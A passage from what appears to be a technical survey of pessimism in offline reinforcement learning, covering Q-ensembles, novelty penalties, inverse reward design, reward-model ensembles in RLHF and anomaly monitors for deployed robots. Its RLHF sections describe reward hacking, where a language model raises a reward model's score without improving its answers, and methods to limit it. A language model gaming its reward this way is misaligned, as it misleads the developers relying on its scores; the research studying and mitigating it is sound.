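In SAC-N and EDAC, all the Q-functions learn from the same target, which uses the minimum over the ensemble. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) argues that this is a mistake because shared pessimistic targets can produce optimistic estimates.

They analyse very wide networks, with "mean minus standard deviation" in place of the minimum. Let the vector $e$ hold one member's errors at the next states and actions in the data, before any bootstrapping. Let the matrix $C$ describe how a change in the target for one logged step changes the network's estimates elsewhere. Repeated bootstrapping then multiplies by $M = I + \gamma C + \gamma^2 C^2 + \cdots$, and the amount subtracted from the average estimate is

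$$\underbrace{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(Me)^2\big]}}_{\text{separate targets}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{M\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[e^2\big]}}_{\text{shared targets}},$$

with squares and roots taken entry by entry. The expression on the left is a standard deviation and can't be negative. The one on the right can be, because $M$ may have negative entries.

Suppose the errors at two places, A and B, are independent and have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. Suppose also that when the target for the step leading to B falls by 1, the network's estimate at A rises by 0.5, as when a fitted line pivots. With shared targets, pessimism lowers the value at B by 1, which lowers the target by 0.99 and raises the estimate at A by 0.495. A's own penalty is only 0.1, so its value is 0.395 higher than it would be without pessimism. With separate targets, each member's error at B affects only its own estimate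 at A. The spread at A is then $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.495^2} = 0.505$, and subtracting it lowers the estimate.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also generated 1,000 small random problems with linear Q-functions, and in 221 of them the shared-target penalty turned into a bonus somewhere. Each problem had only 25 transitions in 60 dimensions, so this frequency is weak evidence of how often the effect occurs in real datasets, but none of the problems was individually designed to produce it.

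Their own algorithm, MSG, trains each Q-function on its own target and applies pessimism only when it updates the policy, by subtracting four or eight standard deviations from the mean. On the two large AntMaze tasks, MSG with 64 Q-functions scored 72.6 and 71.4, compared with about 15 for CQL. Versions with shared targets, which differ from MSG by two lines of code, failed completely on the harder AntMaze tasks, whether they had four Q-functions or 64. The case for separate targets is weaker on the locomotion tasks. With four Q-functions, the shared minimum did as well as MSG, but with 64 it got much worse on 7 of 12 datasets, which is hard to reconcile with An and colleagues' success with hundreds of Q-functions.

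Even with separate targets, an ensemble is not always sufficient on its own. When the logs contain only expert behaviour, the members have no examples of bad actions to learn from, and MSG needed an extra CQL-style term. It sometimes needed this term for Hopper and Walker2d too, where a small deviation can make the robot fall. Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried three ensemble designs that reduce computation by sharing most of the weights between members, but on AntMaze all three failed for most settings. A full ensemble of 64 networks trained at about one-ninth the speed of a single network.

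### Penalising novelty directly

Random network distillation (RND) measures unfamiliarity without an ensemble. One network, with fixed random weights, turns each state and action into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the logged pairs. Its squared error $b(s,a)$ serves as a novelty score because it should be low on pairs like those it trained on and high on others. The fire door causes no false alarm here because the first network always gives the same output for the same input.

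Exploring agents add this score to their reward. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, subtract it, using the target

$$r + \gamma\big[Q(s',a') - \alpha\, b(s',a')\big].$$

Subtracting $b(s,a)$ from the logged reward would have almost no effect, since the score is close to zero for every logged pair. The unfamiliar actions enter through the next action, $a'$.

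Rezaeifar and colleagues reported in 2022 that RND could not distinguish logged actions from unfamiliar ones well enough for this purpose. When Nikulin and colleagues repeated the test on Walker2d data, RND separated the two kinds of action about as well as a trained ensemble of 25 Q-functions. They suspect that the imitating network in the earlier study was too small, but couldn't confirm this because the published settings were incomplete.

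A policy trained with this penalty still did badly. The problem remained when the Q-function was removed and the policy was trained only to keep the novelty score low. This should have made it copy the logged actions, but it failed to, and in some cases moved further away from them. The score was high in the right places, but its gradient did not reliably guide the policy towards the logged actions. The fix was to have the state rescale and shift the features that the random network computes from the action. In a two-dimensional example, the gradients then pointed smoothly towards the logged action from everywhere.

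With this change, SAC-RND averaged 85.2 on the 18 locomotion datasets, the same as EDAC, using two Q-functions instead of dozens. It averaged 76.6 on AntMaze, though on one maze it scored 65.5 with a standard deviation of 35.7 between training runs. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) describes a successor with higher average scores and less variation. The paper lists a score of 19.6 for SAC-RND on random Hopper data, where Nikulin and colleagues reported 31.3, so the original figures may be hard to reproduce.

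One disadvantage of a novelty score compared with a Q-ensemble is that it measures how unfamiliar an action is but not how uncertain its value is. A new action with an obvious outcome gets the same penalty as an equally unfamiliar one that might end on the stairs.

### Too much pessimism

CQL's penalty can be largest for the best policy. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the logged actions in some state are good and the rest are bad. By the formula above, CQL lowers the estimated value of a policy that always takes the good action by $\alpha(1/p - 1)$. This penalty is $\alpha$ if half the logged actions are good and $9\alpha$ if only a tenth are.

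Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested CQL on mixtures of random and expert data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Its scores fell as the random share rose from 50 to 90 percent. Each mixture had a million transitions, so the number of expert transitions also fell, from 500,000 to 100,000. Excessive pessimism may therefore explain only part of the drop in scores. Zhang and colleagues propose training more often on rare kinds of transition and raising the values of logged actions more strongly, up to a tolerance $\Delta$. In the junction example with $\Delta = 1$, the policy's value would fall by $0.78\alpha$ instead of $1.78\alpha$. With $\Delta$ at 1.78 or more, no penalty would remain, so the tolerance is another setting that needs tuning.

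A more recent reply is to penalise only some unfamiliar actions. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose DOSER, which trains one network to remove artificial noise from logged actions and another to do the same for logged states. If the first network restores an action badly, DOSER treats the action as unfamiliar and uses a learned dynamics model to predict the state it leads to. If that state is unfamiliar, or worth less than the state that the best familiar action leads to, DOSER lowers the action's Q-value towards the lowest possible value. Otherwise it gives the action a bonus. Cutting diagonally across the lobby to reach the east corridor sooner would get a bonus, while turning into the unlogged north corridor would be penalised.

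DOSER averaged 93.2 on nine locomotion datasets, against 77.6 for CQL. Only a small part of that gain comes from treating unfamiliar actions selectively. A version that penalised every unfamiliar action alike averaged 91.6, and one that penalised only the harmful ones, with no bonus, averaged 92.1. The selective step also depends on predictions for actions outside the logs, where a dynamics model is least reliable. If the model wrongly predicted that turning north leads straight to the ward door, a familiar place with a high value, DOSER would give a bonus for driving towards the stairs. Wang and colleagues name this dependence as a limitation.

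Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave the learner's loss as it is and change the action $a'$ in the target. They use half the gap between two Q-functions as the uncertainty, subtract it from the Q-functions' average to get a lower bound, and move $a'$ a short way in the direction that raises this bound. The step can increase uncertainty, although they describe it as a move towards lower uncertainty. If it raises the average by 3 and the half-gap by 1, the lower bound rises by 2 even though the Q-functions disagree more about the new action than the old one.

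### Tuning without a test drive

All these methods have a setting for the strength of the pessimism, and the right value depends on the data. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 1 and found that narrow datasets needed a large penalty to prevent overestimation, while varied datasets did better with a small one.

Researchers usually choose the setting by running the candidate policies in the simulator, because the learner's own estimates are misleading here too. In CQL, a smaller $\alpha$ raises the estimate for the same policy, so picking the setting with the highest estimate would tend to pick the least pessimistic one. A related problem, which Kumar and colleagues acknowledged, is that offline learners can overfit and have no counterpart to the held-back test data that engineers use to decide when to stop training a classifier.

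Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest starting with strong pessimism, finding a workable weight for the CQL-style term, and only then checking whether less pessimism gives a better policy. This order is sensible for a hospital because the first policies tested are the least likely to try something new. Checking them still requires trips in the building. Sensitivity to such choices may also be why CQL's published scores have been difficult to match. An and colleagues got 35.2 on the pen task with human demonstrations, compared with 55.8 in the original paper, and Ghasemipour and colleagues could not reproduce CQL's AntMaze scores despite extensive tuning.

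### Where these methods stand on the benchmarks

The table gives average D4RL scores on nine locomotion datasets (three robots, each with medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data) and six AntMaze tasks. RORL is an ensemble method from 2022 with up to 20 Q-functions. The scores come from several papers with different amounts of tuning, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

| Method | Year | Source of pessimism | Locomotion | AntMaze |
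| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CQL | 2020 | Policy's preferences compared with the data | 77.6 | 50.6 |
| SAC-N | 2021 | Lowest of up to 500 Q-functions | 92.7 | 0 |
| EDAC | 2021 | Lowest of up to 50 diversified Q-functions | 93.5 | 0 |
| MSG | 2022 | Spread of 64 Q-functions with separate targets | – | 83.6 |
| RORL | 2022 | Ensemble of up to 20 Q-functions | 96.8 | 65.2 |
| SAC-RND | 2023 | Novelty score | 91.4 | 76.6 |
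| DOSER | 2026 | Novelty score and predicted outcome | 93.2 | – |

CQL is now a baseline that newer methods routinely beat. On locomotion, though, the newest method in the table is no better than EDAC was in 2021. Wang and colleagues left Q-ensembles out of their comparison, which makes DOSER's lead look larger than it is. These datasets are probably no longer useful for telling good methods apart.

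The methods still differ on AntMaze, but their order changes. The zeros for SAC-N and EDAC come from Nikulin and colleagues, who could not get either method to reach the goal. The most likely reason, given by Ghasemipour and colleagues, is that a reward at the end of a maze has to pass through a long chain of bootstrapped targets, where sharing the pessimism at every step does the most damage.

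## Pessimism when the reward is learned or wrong

MOPO and CQL guard against errors in a dynamics model or a Q-value, but they treat the logged reward as correct. Whether an engineer writes the reward by hand or trains a network to predict people's judgements, it can be wrong in situations that nobody anticipated. The training rewards can also fit two goals equally well, as they did in the CoinRun experiment. A pessimistic agent can allow for this uncertainty by valuing each outcome near the low end of the range consistent with the evidence about the goal.

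### A stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer who builds a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. Her reward function favours short routes and dirt paths, and it works well on her training map. Later the robot comes to a field of lava, which she never considered. The value her function gives lava is therefore accidental, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it.

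Their remedy is to treat the written reward, called the proxy, as evidence about what the engineer wants. They assume that she tends to write rewards that lead to behaviour she likes on the training map. Let $\phi$ count the squares of each terrain on a route, so that the route's reward is $w^\top\phi$ for some weights $w$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average counts when the robot follows the proxy $\tilde w$ in training. If the true weights are $w$, the probability that she writes $\tilde w$ is proportional to $e^{\beta w^\top\tilde\phi}$, where $\beta$ now stands for her skill at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives

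$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{\beta w^\top \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

where $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the proxies she could have written.

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one across 8 squares of dirt and one across 4 squares of grass. The robot's penalty for dirt is fixed at 1 per square. It assigns equal probability to grass penalties of 1 and 5 per square, and to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. The engineer's proxy reward sets the penalty at 1 for dirt and 5 for grass and leaves the lava weight at 0, so the robot takes the dirt route in training.

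If the true reward for grass is −5, the dirt route is worth −8 and the grass route −20. With $\beta = 0.5$ and one possible proxy for each route, the engineer writes the proxy that leads over dirt with probability $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{-10}) = 0.998$. If the true reward for grass is −1, the routes are worth −8 and −4, and the probability is $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{-2}) = 0.119$. Her choice of the dirt proxy therefore raises the probability that the reward for grass is −5 from 0.5 to 0.89. Neither route crosses lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero and its three possible values remain equally likely.

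On a new map, the robot can cross 3 squares of lava or go around them over 7 squares of dirt. The proxy reward is 0 for the lava route and −7 for the dirt route, so a robot that follows the proxy crosses the lava. A robot that maximises expected reward does the same, because the candidate rewards for a lava square (−10, 0 and +10) average to zero. Uncertainty about the reward doesn't change the route unless the planner is also cautious. A planner that uses the worst candidate values the lava route at −30, so it takes the dirt route and would accept one of up to 29 squares.

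The worst case depends on where each candidate reward has its zero. Suppose route A is worth 5 under one candidate and 1 under another, while route B is worth 3 and 2. B has the better worst case, 2 against 1. If we subtract 4 from both routes under the first candidate, that candidate still ranks A above B, but A now has the better worst case, 1 against −1. The planner therefore needs a common reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several and got the best results by setting the value of the average training behaviour to zero under every candidate. With the starting position as the reference point, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.

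The method was tested on small simulated maps with 5 percent lava. In the easiest version, the robot had a sensor for each terrain, including lava. In a harder version, it had only 50 noisy readings per square, and the engineer had fitted her reward to examples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot avoided the lava in both. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the three known terrains, because the classifier could label lava as target and so hide from the robot that the terrain was unfamiliar.

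Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same caution would keep the robot away from a pot of gold. The method also fails if no candidate reward is close to the true one, and their version needs linear rewards and a planning problem small enough to solve repeatedly. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) does not need linear rewards and requires only that the robot can update a prior over rewards, at least approximately.

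### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

An ordinary offline learner treats its reward as correct, but its pessimism can still protect it from a bad one. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, including CQL. On several Hopper datasets, agents trained on these wrong rewards outperformed both the policy that had collected the data and a policy trained to copy it. Some also outperformed agents trained on the true reward.

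Their explanation has two parts. The first is that a sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves as if it were solving

$$\max_\pi\; V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\pi_{c} \le 0,$$

where $\tilde r$ is the wrong reward and $c$ is 1 outside the support of the data and 0 inside it. It maximises the wrong reward, but only among policies that stay within the data for the long term. Li, Misra and colleagues call this a survival instinct. The second part is a favourable bias in the data. If every policy that stays within the data is a good one, the reward hardly matters.

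Suppose a negated reward gives Hopper −0.5 for every step it stays upright. With $\gamma = 0.99$, hopping forever has a return of −50. Falling after 50 steps has a return of about −20 if the learner expects zero reward afterwards, so that learner would fall on purpose. A pessimistic learner has no data on what follows a fall, so it assumes the worst possible reward, −1, at every later step. The discounted sum of those rewards is −100 at the time of the fall, or about −61 from the start. Falling then has a return of about −80, which is worse than hopping forever, so the pessimistic learner keeps Hopper upright.

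This depends on how the logs record a fall. Li, Misra and colleagues removed the transitions that marked the end of an episode from the Hopper and Walker2d data before training on wrong rewards. If they had kept those transitions, a learner with a negated reward could have learned from the data that falling ends its losses.

The datasets differ in how much they favour good behaviour. An episode of Hopper or Walker2d ends when the robot falls, so in most of their datasets the longer runs are also better. On three of these datasets, the two algorithms with the strongest guarantees of pessimism generally did well with wrong rewards. CQL was much less robust and failed almost completely on Walker2d. Expert data also worked, because staying within it amounts to copying an expert. The effect was weaker on data from many different policies, which contains many ways of staying upright. Outside the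 expert data, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than copying on HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps however badly the robot runs.

High scores on Hopper and Walker2d may therefore depend less on the reward than they seem to. Li, Misra and colleagues suggest training every new algorithm on wrong rewards as a control. The result also complicates the usual advice to collect varied data. Wider coverage lets a learner find better policies if the reward is right, but if the reward is wrong, it also gives the learner more bad policies to choose from.

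Li, Misra and colleagues warn that the bias can also work against the designers. Suppose the hospital's old software discarded any trip in which the robot waited more than a minute for patients to pass. The logs then contain only trips in which it waited briefly or pushed through. If the hospital now adds a reward for giving way, a pessimistic robot will still avoid long waits because they are unfamiliar, even though the reward correctly encourages them. A designer who relies on the survival instinct is in effect specifying part of the goal through the choice of data instead of the reward, and mistakes there may be harder to notice.

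### Ensembles of reward models

The reward for a language model is hard to write by hand, so developers learn it from human comparisons. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model $r$ so that $\sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2))$ predicts the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to $y_2$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. They then train the language model, which is the policy, to write answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A simpler method, best-of-$n$, has the model write $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. Both methods search for high scores, so they tend to find answers that the reward model overrates. Raising the score without improving the answer is called reward hacking.

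Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. Suppose eight of ten models give a suspicious answer a score of 1 and the other two give it −1, while all ten give a plain answer 0.5. The plain answer scores 0.5 under all three rules. The suspicious answer has a mean of 0.6, a minimum of −1 and a variance of 0.64, so it scores 0.28 under the third rule with $\lambda = 0.5$. It therefore ranks above the plain answer under the mean, but below it under the other two rules.

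One formula covers all three rules, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show:

$$\tilde r = -\kappa \log\left(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K e^{-r_i/\kappa}\right).$$

For large $\kappa$ this is the mean of the $K$ scores, and as $\kappa$ approaches zero it becomes the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus $1/(2\kappa)$ times the variance. For the suspicious answer, $\kappa = 0.1$ gives −0.84, but the variance rule gives −2.6, which is lower than any of the ten scores. The variance rule can therefore be too pessimistic when the models split into two groups. It is also noisy in small ensembles, since the variance estimate from five models is typically off by about 71 percent. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, so we can use their formula to see what the rules assume but not which works best.

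Coste and colleagues tested the rules using a large reward model in place of human judges. It labelled the training data for the small reward models and measured the true quality of the final answers. In one condition, they flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-$n$ and up to 12,500 answers per question, ensembles of five improved the final score by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance rule showed no reward hacking, but the mean did when labels were noisy. When they trained the language model instead of selecting among its answers, the minimum and the variance rule also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model to prevent hacking. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times larger, which reduced performance considerably.

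Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion the same year, using data from human judges. In the summarisation task, best-of-$n$ with a single reward model of their largest size beat the starting model 85.3 percent of the time. Ensembles whose members shared their pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, reached 87.3 percent, and ensembles of separately pretrained members reached 90 percent. Averaging the members' scores usually worked as well as any cautious rule, and taking the minimum was generally worse.

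They also had to give the models' scores a common reference point. The preference formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so each model can add any constant to all its scores for a given question, which makes the minimum across models meaningless. They fixed this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Ensembles did not remove mistakes that all their members shared, such as overlong summaries. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50 percent. In the human data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, so people had shown no preference for them. Summarizers trained for quality also copied far more from the source, while those trained for factual accuracy dropped numbers, presumably because leaving them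 out avoids errors. These mistakes probably persisted because all the reward models extrapolated in the same way from ordinary answers to extreme ones, which none of the three rules can correct.

### Results from 2026

More recent tests confirm that adding reward models brings little independent information. Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models gave about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. They also had five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0 percent of the problems, and choosing by the minimum or with an uncertainty penalty gave one for 10.8 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The five models together did 2.8 percentage points better than an average single one. The language model that wrote the answers was very weak, with only 3 percent of them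 correct, so the test had little power to distinguish between the rules.

The choice of starting model may matter more than the rule. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, found that model size and initialisation had the largest effect. Most earlier work started from general language models and could have done better by starting from models already tuned to predict preferences.

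Another approach penalises unfamiliar answers directly, so it can work even when all the reward models would agree. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adapts random network distillation, the novelty score used in SAC-RND. The method trains a small novelty network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtracts the network's error from the reward. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when a small language model wrote 512 candidates per problem. The novelty network was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard mixes many kinds of reasoning.

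| Rule for choosing an answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest reward | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Lowest novelty, ignoring the reward | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| Highest reward minus novelty penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

The penalty raised accuracy by almost 10 points on GSM8K, a much clearer gain than Afrin and Shihab got from any rule for combining scores, although the two tests are not directly comparable. On the other two sets, the best rule was to ignore the reward and pick the most typical answer. This resembles the survival instinct, since typical answers were good enough that staying close to them worked better than following a poor reward. Picking the most typical answer would work less well where the best answers are unusual. The main results come from one 3-billion-parameter language model and one reward model.

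The choice of features also matters. At the best penalty strength, reproducing the reward model's own features gave 81.0 percent on GSM8K, against 74.9 percent for the features of a random network. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also penalises distance from typical answers in a reward model's features. Its penalty has almost the same form as the one Jin and colleagues derived for linear problems, so it can be justified as pessimism in a similar way.

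### Does caution beforehand make hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that more conservative offline training led to more reward hacking later. They trained a language model with 14 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it minimises

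$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. A larger $\beta$ keeps the new policy closer to the old one, and this is the sense in which the training is conservative. Sahoo and colleagues used $\beta$ values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each policy further against the mean score of three reward models, and tracked its true accuracy on GSM8K.

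Sahoo and colleagues measured hacking by the gap between the reward models' score and the true accuracy, each divided by its starting value. The gap summed over the run was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, increasing with $\beta$. The rank correlation is 1.0, but three unrelated numbers would come out in increasing order one time in six. They report one total per setting and no measure of variation between runs.

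The measure itself is a bigger problem. The gap was negative for most of the run, so true accuracy had risen more from its starting point than the reward models' score had. By Sahoo and colleagues' own definition, a negative gap is a sign that the reward models underestimate performance, but they interpret it as overestimation. Their total also counts only the steps where the gap is positive, so a gap that alternates between +1 and −5 would add to the total at every other step, even though the policy was improving faster than its score.

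The gap fell as low as −3 million with the least conservative policy. A starting accuracy of zero could explain this, because the formula would then divide by a constant of about 0.00000012, turning a later accuracy of 36 percent into 3 million. If so, the figure does not measure hacking, and the policy may simply have improved at mathematics.

The proposed mechanism does not fit the measurements either. The three policies' answers were almost equally varied, as measured by entropy, although conservative training was supposed to make them less varied. The most conservative policy's answers were also the closest to the reward models' training data, although the training was supposed to push answers away from it. In the paper's theorem, entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but in the appendix proof, it increases. Only the disagreement among the reward models changed as predicted, from 1.80 to 2.03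 and 2.09.

The second stage of training differed between the policies because its penalty for moving away from the starting point also grew with $\beta$. Any difference in hacking could therefore come from that stage instead of the first. The second stage also used the mean of the reward models and subtracted nothing for their disagreement, so the experiment does not test pessimism about the reward.

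The worry is still reasonable, because staying close to an old policy does not guarantee that a reward model trained on other data will be accurate near that policy. To test this, researchers would need more values of $\beta$, several runs of each, the same penalty in every second stage, and a report of accuracy alongside the reward models' scores.

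## Monitors for deployed agents

Pessimism during training cannot protect a robot from changes that happen after its logs end. If the cleaners start waxing the east corridor next spring, a penalty computed from this year's trips will not account for it. A monitor is meant to catch such changes by computing a score at every step while the agent runs and raising an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

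### Fitting a score and setting a threshold

An engineer first runs the trained policy under normal conditions and records the states, actions and next states. She fits a score to some of these runs, sets the threshold on others, and then computes the score while the deployed agent runs.

The runs used to fit a score must be separate from those used to set its alarm threshold, because the score comes out too low on the data it was fitted to. For example, if the Mahalanobis distance (explained below) is fitted to 30 independent readings of eight normally distributed numbers, the squared distance averages 8 on those readings but 12.4 on new readings from the same conditions. A threshold set on the first 30 would cause many false alarms. In their follow-up to OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues used four separate sets of clean runs per policy: 30 for fitting, 20 to measure how normal scores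 change during a run, 20 for the threshold and 20 for testing.

Most of the thresholds are set at the 95th percentile of the clean scores, so about 5 percent of normal steps set off an alarm, or about 25 false alarms on a 500-step hospital trip. A hospital would want far fewer, but reducing them would also make alarms later and rarer when something is really wrong.

### Distance from familiar states

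The simplest monitors look at one state at a time. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state $x$ lies from the average clean state $\mu$, allowing for how the numbers usually vary together:

$$z = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the clean states. Suppose the robot's two wheels each average 1 metre per second in a straight corridor, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.95. If both wheels run at 1.3, the robot is going a little fast and $z$ is 2.3. If one runs at 1.2 and the other at 0.8, $z$ is 40, although each speed is unremarkable by itself.

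Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply this distance to game images. Instead of pixels, they use the features $f(s)$ that the policy network computes just before it chooses an action, reduced to 50 numbers. They fit a separate mean and covariance for each action $c$ and take the distance to the nearest cluster:

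$$M(s) = \min_c\, (f(s)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (f(s)-\mu_c).$$

If the features in a cluster are normally distributed, the distance to that cluster follows a chi-squared distribution, so the threshold can be calculated without calibration runs. For a feature vector of 50 numbers and a 5 percent false alarm rate, the threshold is 67.5.

Their own results are a good argument for calibration runs. In each test, half the images were normal. On the racing game Enduro, the method classified 99.4 percent of images correctly when the other half carried adversarial noise, so its false-alarm rate was at most 1.2 percent instead of 5 percent. One reason is that taking the nearest cluster can only lower an image's anomaly score. A robust version, which fits each cluster to its most compact subset of states, had the same accuracy, 95.9 percent, on each of five different anomalies. It therefore probably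 detected every anomalous image and raised false alarms on 8.2 percent of normal ones. On images from another game, Tutankham, its accuracy was 95.9 percent, against 56.2 percent for the standard version, but some of that lead may come only from a more sensitive threshold.

Policy features also discard information the policy doesn't need. Neither version could distinguish Asterix images from Space Invaders images when the policy was trained on Asterix (49.4 and 46.4 percent correct).

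Kernel density estimation drops the assumption that normal states form one elliptical cloud. It places a small bump $K_h$ of width $h$ on each of the clean states $c_1,\dots,c_n$. A new state gets a high score where the bumps are low on average:

$$z = -\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j} K_h(x-c_j)\Big).$$

This method works badly when a state consists of many numbers, because the clean states are then too sparse. In the follow-up by Mittag and colleagues, its AUROC was higher than that of the Mahalanobis distance on a lunar lander with 8 numbers per state (0.816 against 0.753), but much lower on a simulated humanoid with 45 (0.666 against 0.959).

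Neither method uses the actions or the order of states, so both can barely detect a lagging position sensor. They scored 0.50 and 0.51 on that fault in the lunar lander.

### Statistics of the last few seconds

Nasvytis and colleagues built a detector called DEXTER for faults like the smudged camera lens, which show up only over a series of readings. For each number in the state, it takes the last ten readings and computes 794 statistics, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive readings. A separate isolation forest for each number scores its statistics, and DEXTER averages the scores. Each forest splits the clean data at random values until every point stands alone, which tends to take only a few splits for an unusual point.

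When Nasvytis and colleagues changed only the time pattern of the noise in an agent's readings, DEXTER had the best AUROC in 17 of 18 settings. PEDM, a detector based on a dynamics model, did better on sudden, severe faults. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, PEDM's AUROC for severe faults was between 0.90 and 1.00, while DEXTER's was between 0.55 and 0.71. With the same kind of alarm rule for both, PEDM raised an alarm in one to three steps, while DEXTER took at least 50 because its window needs time to fill with abnormal readings. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

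Averaging over forests can also weaken a fault's effect on the score. If one forest's score jumps from 0.5 to 0.9, the average of 8 forests rises to 0.55, but the average of 45 rises only to 0.509. Because each forest handles one number, DEXTER also has no direct measure of how the numbers relate, such as the mismatch between the robot's wheels. One fault injected in the follow-up shuffles some of the readings in time, which breaks those relations. For this fault in the game Breakout, Mittag and colleagues measured 0.668 for DEXTER and 0.898 for the plain Mahalanobis distance.

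Most of the 794 statistics may be unnecessary. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, keep the isolation forests but use just two features of each window $x_1,\dots,x_w$. One is the mean. The other is the similarity between the latest reading and the earlier ones,

$$k = s\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w-x_i)^2\right),$$

where $s$ and $\sigma$ are settings. Suppose a reading that is normally steady at 0 begins to flip between 0.1 and −0.1. Over ten readings the mean stays at 0, but with $s=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.2$ the similarity drops from 1 to 0.37.

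DEEDEE matched or beat DEXTER in 7 of 12 tests with noise in the readings, and beat it in 10 of 12 with noise in the underlying state. It trained in about 2 seconds instead of 20 minutes. But Aljaafari and colleagues tuned $\sigma$ on 100 validation episodes. If those contained injected anomalies, the tuning used information that an engineer in a hospital would not have.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

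PEDM, short for probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, comes from Haider and colleagues. It uses the kind of ensemble that MOPO trains, but for a different purpose. Ensemble disagreement ignores the actual outcome, whereas PEDM waits for it. In the version that Mittag and colleagues tested, each of $M$ members draws $K$ possible next states, and the score is the squared distance from the real next state to the closest of them:

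$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\,\big\|s_{t+1}-\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\big\|^2.$$

Taking the minimum keeps ordinary randomness from setting off alarms. At the fire door, where the robot moves either two metres or none, each member learns a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. With 100 draws in all, the closest draw is typically within about 2 centimetres of whichever outcome occurs.

The same minimum can also make the monitor miss a fault. If a wheel jams and the robot stops after one metre, which has never happened at that door, the closest draw will be even nearer to the observed outcome, because the model puts most of its draws there. A model that could represent two separate outcomes would not have this problem.

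Some agents already contain a suitable predictor in the form of a world model, a dynamics model, often for camera images, in which the agent can practise or plan. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) score novelty by the mismatch between the states the model generates and the observations the agent receives. They report better detection than general-purpose and RL-specific methods on grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots.

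This seems a sensible use of a world model. Berger and colleagues found that such models drift back towards familiar states when they run for long without observations, which makes disagreement too low. A monitor that compares predictions with observations should benefit from that drift, since it increases the mismatch. But the score has the usual weakness of prediction error, so unpredictable images on a television in the waiting room could cause alarms. Zollicoffer and colleagues also count a sudden visual change as a novelty, so yellow paint is a correct detection by their definition.

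### Adding up small deviations

A worn wheel may make every prediction slightly worse without ever causing a large error. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method from 1954 for this case. It takes any score $e_t$, subtracts its normal average $\nu$ and a small allowance $k$, and adds up what remains, never letting the total fall below zero:

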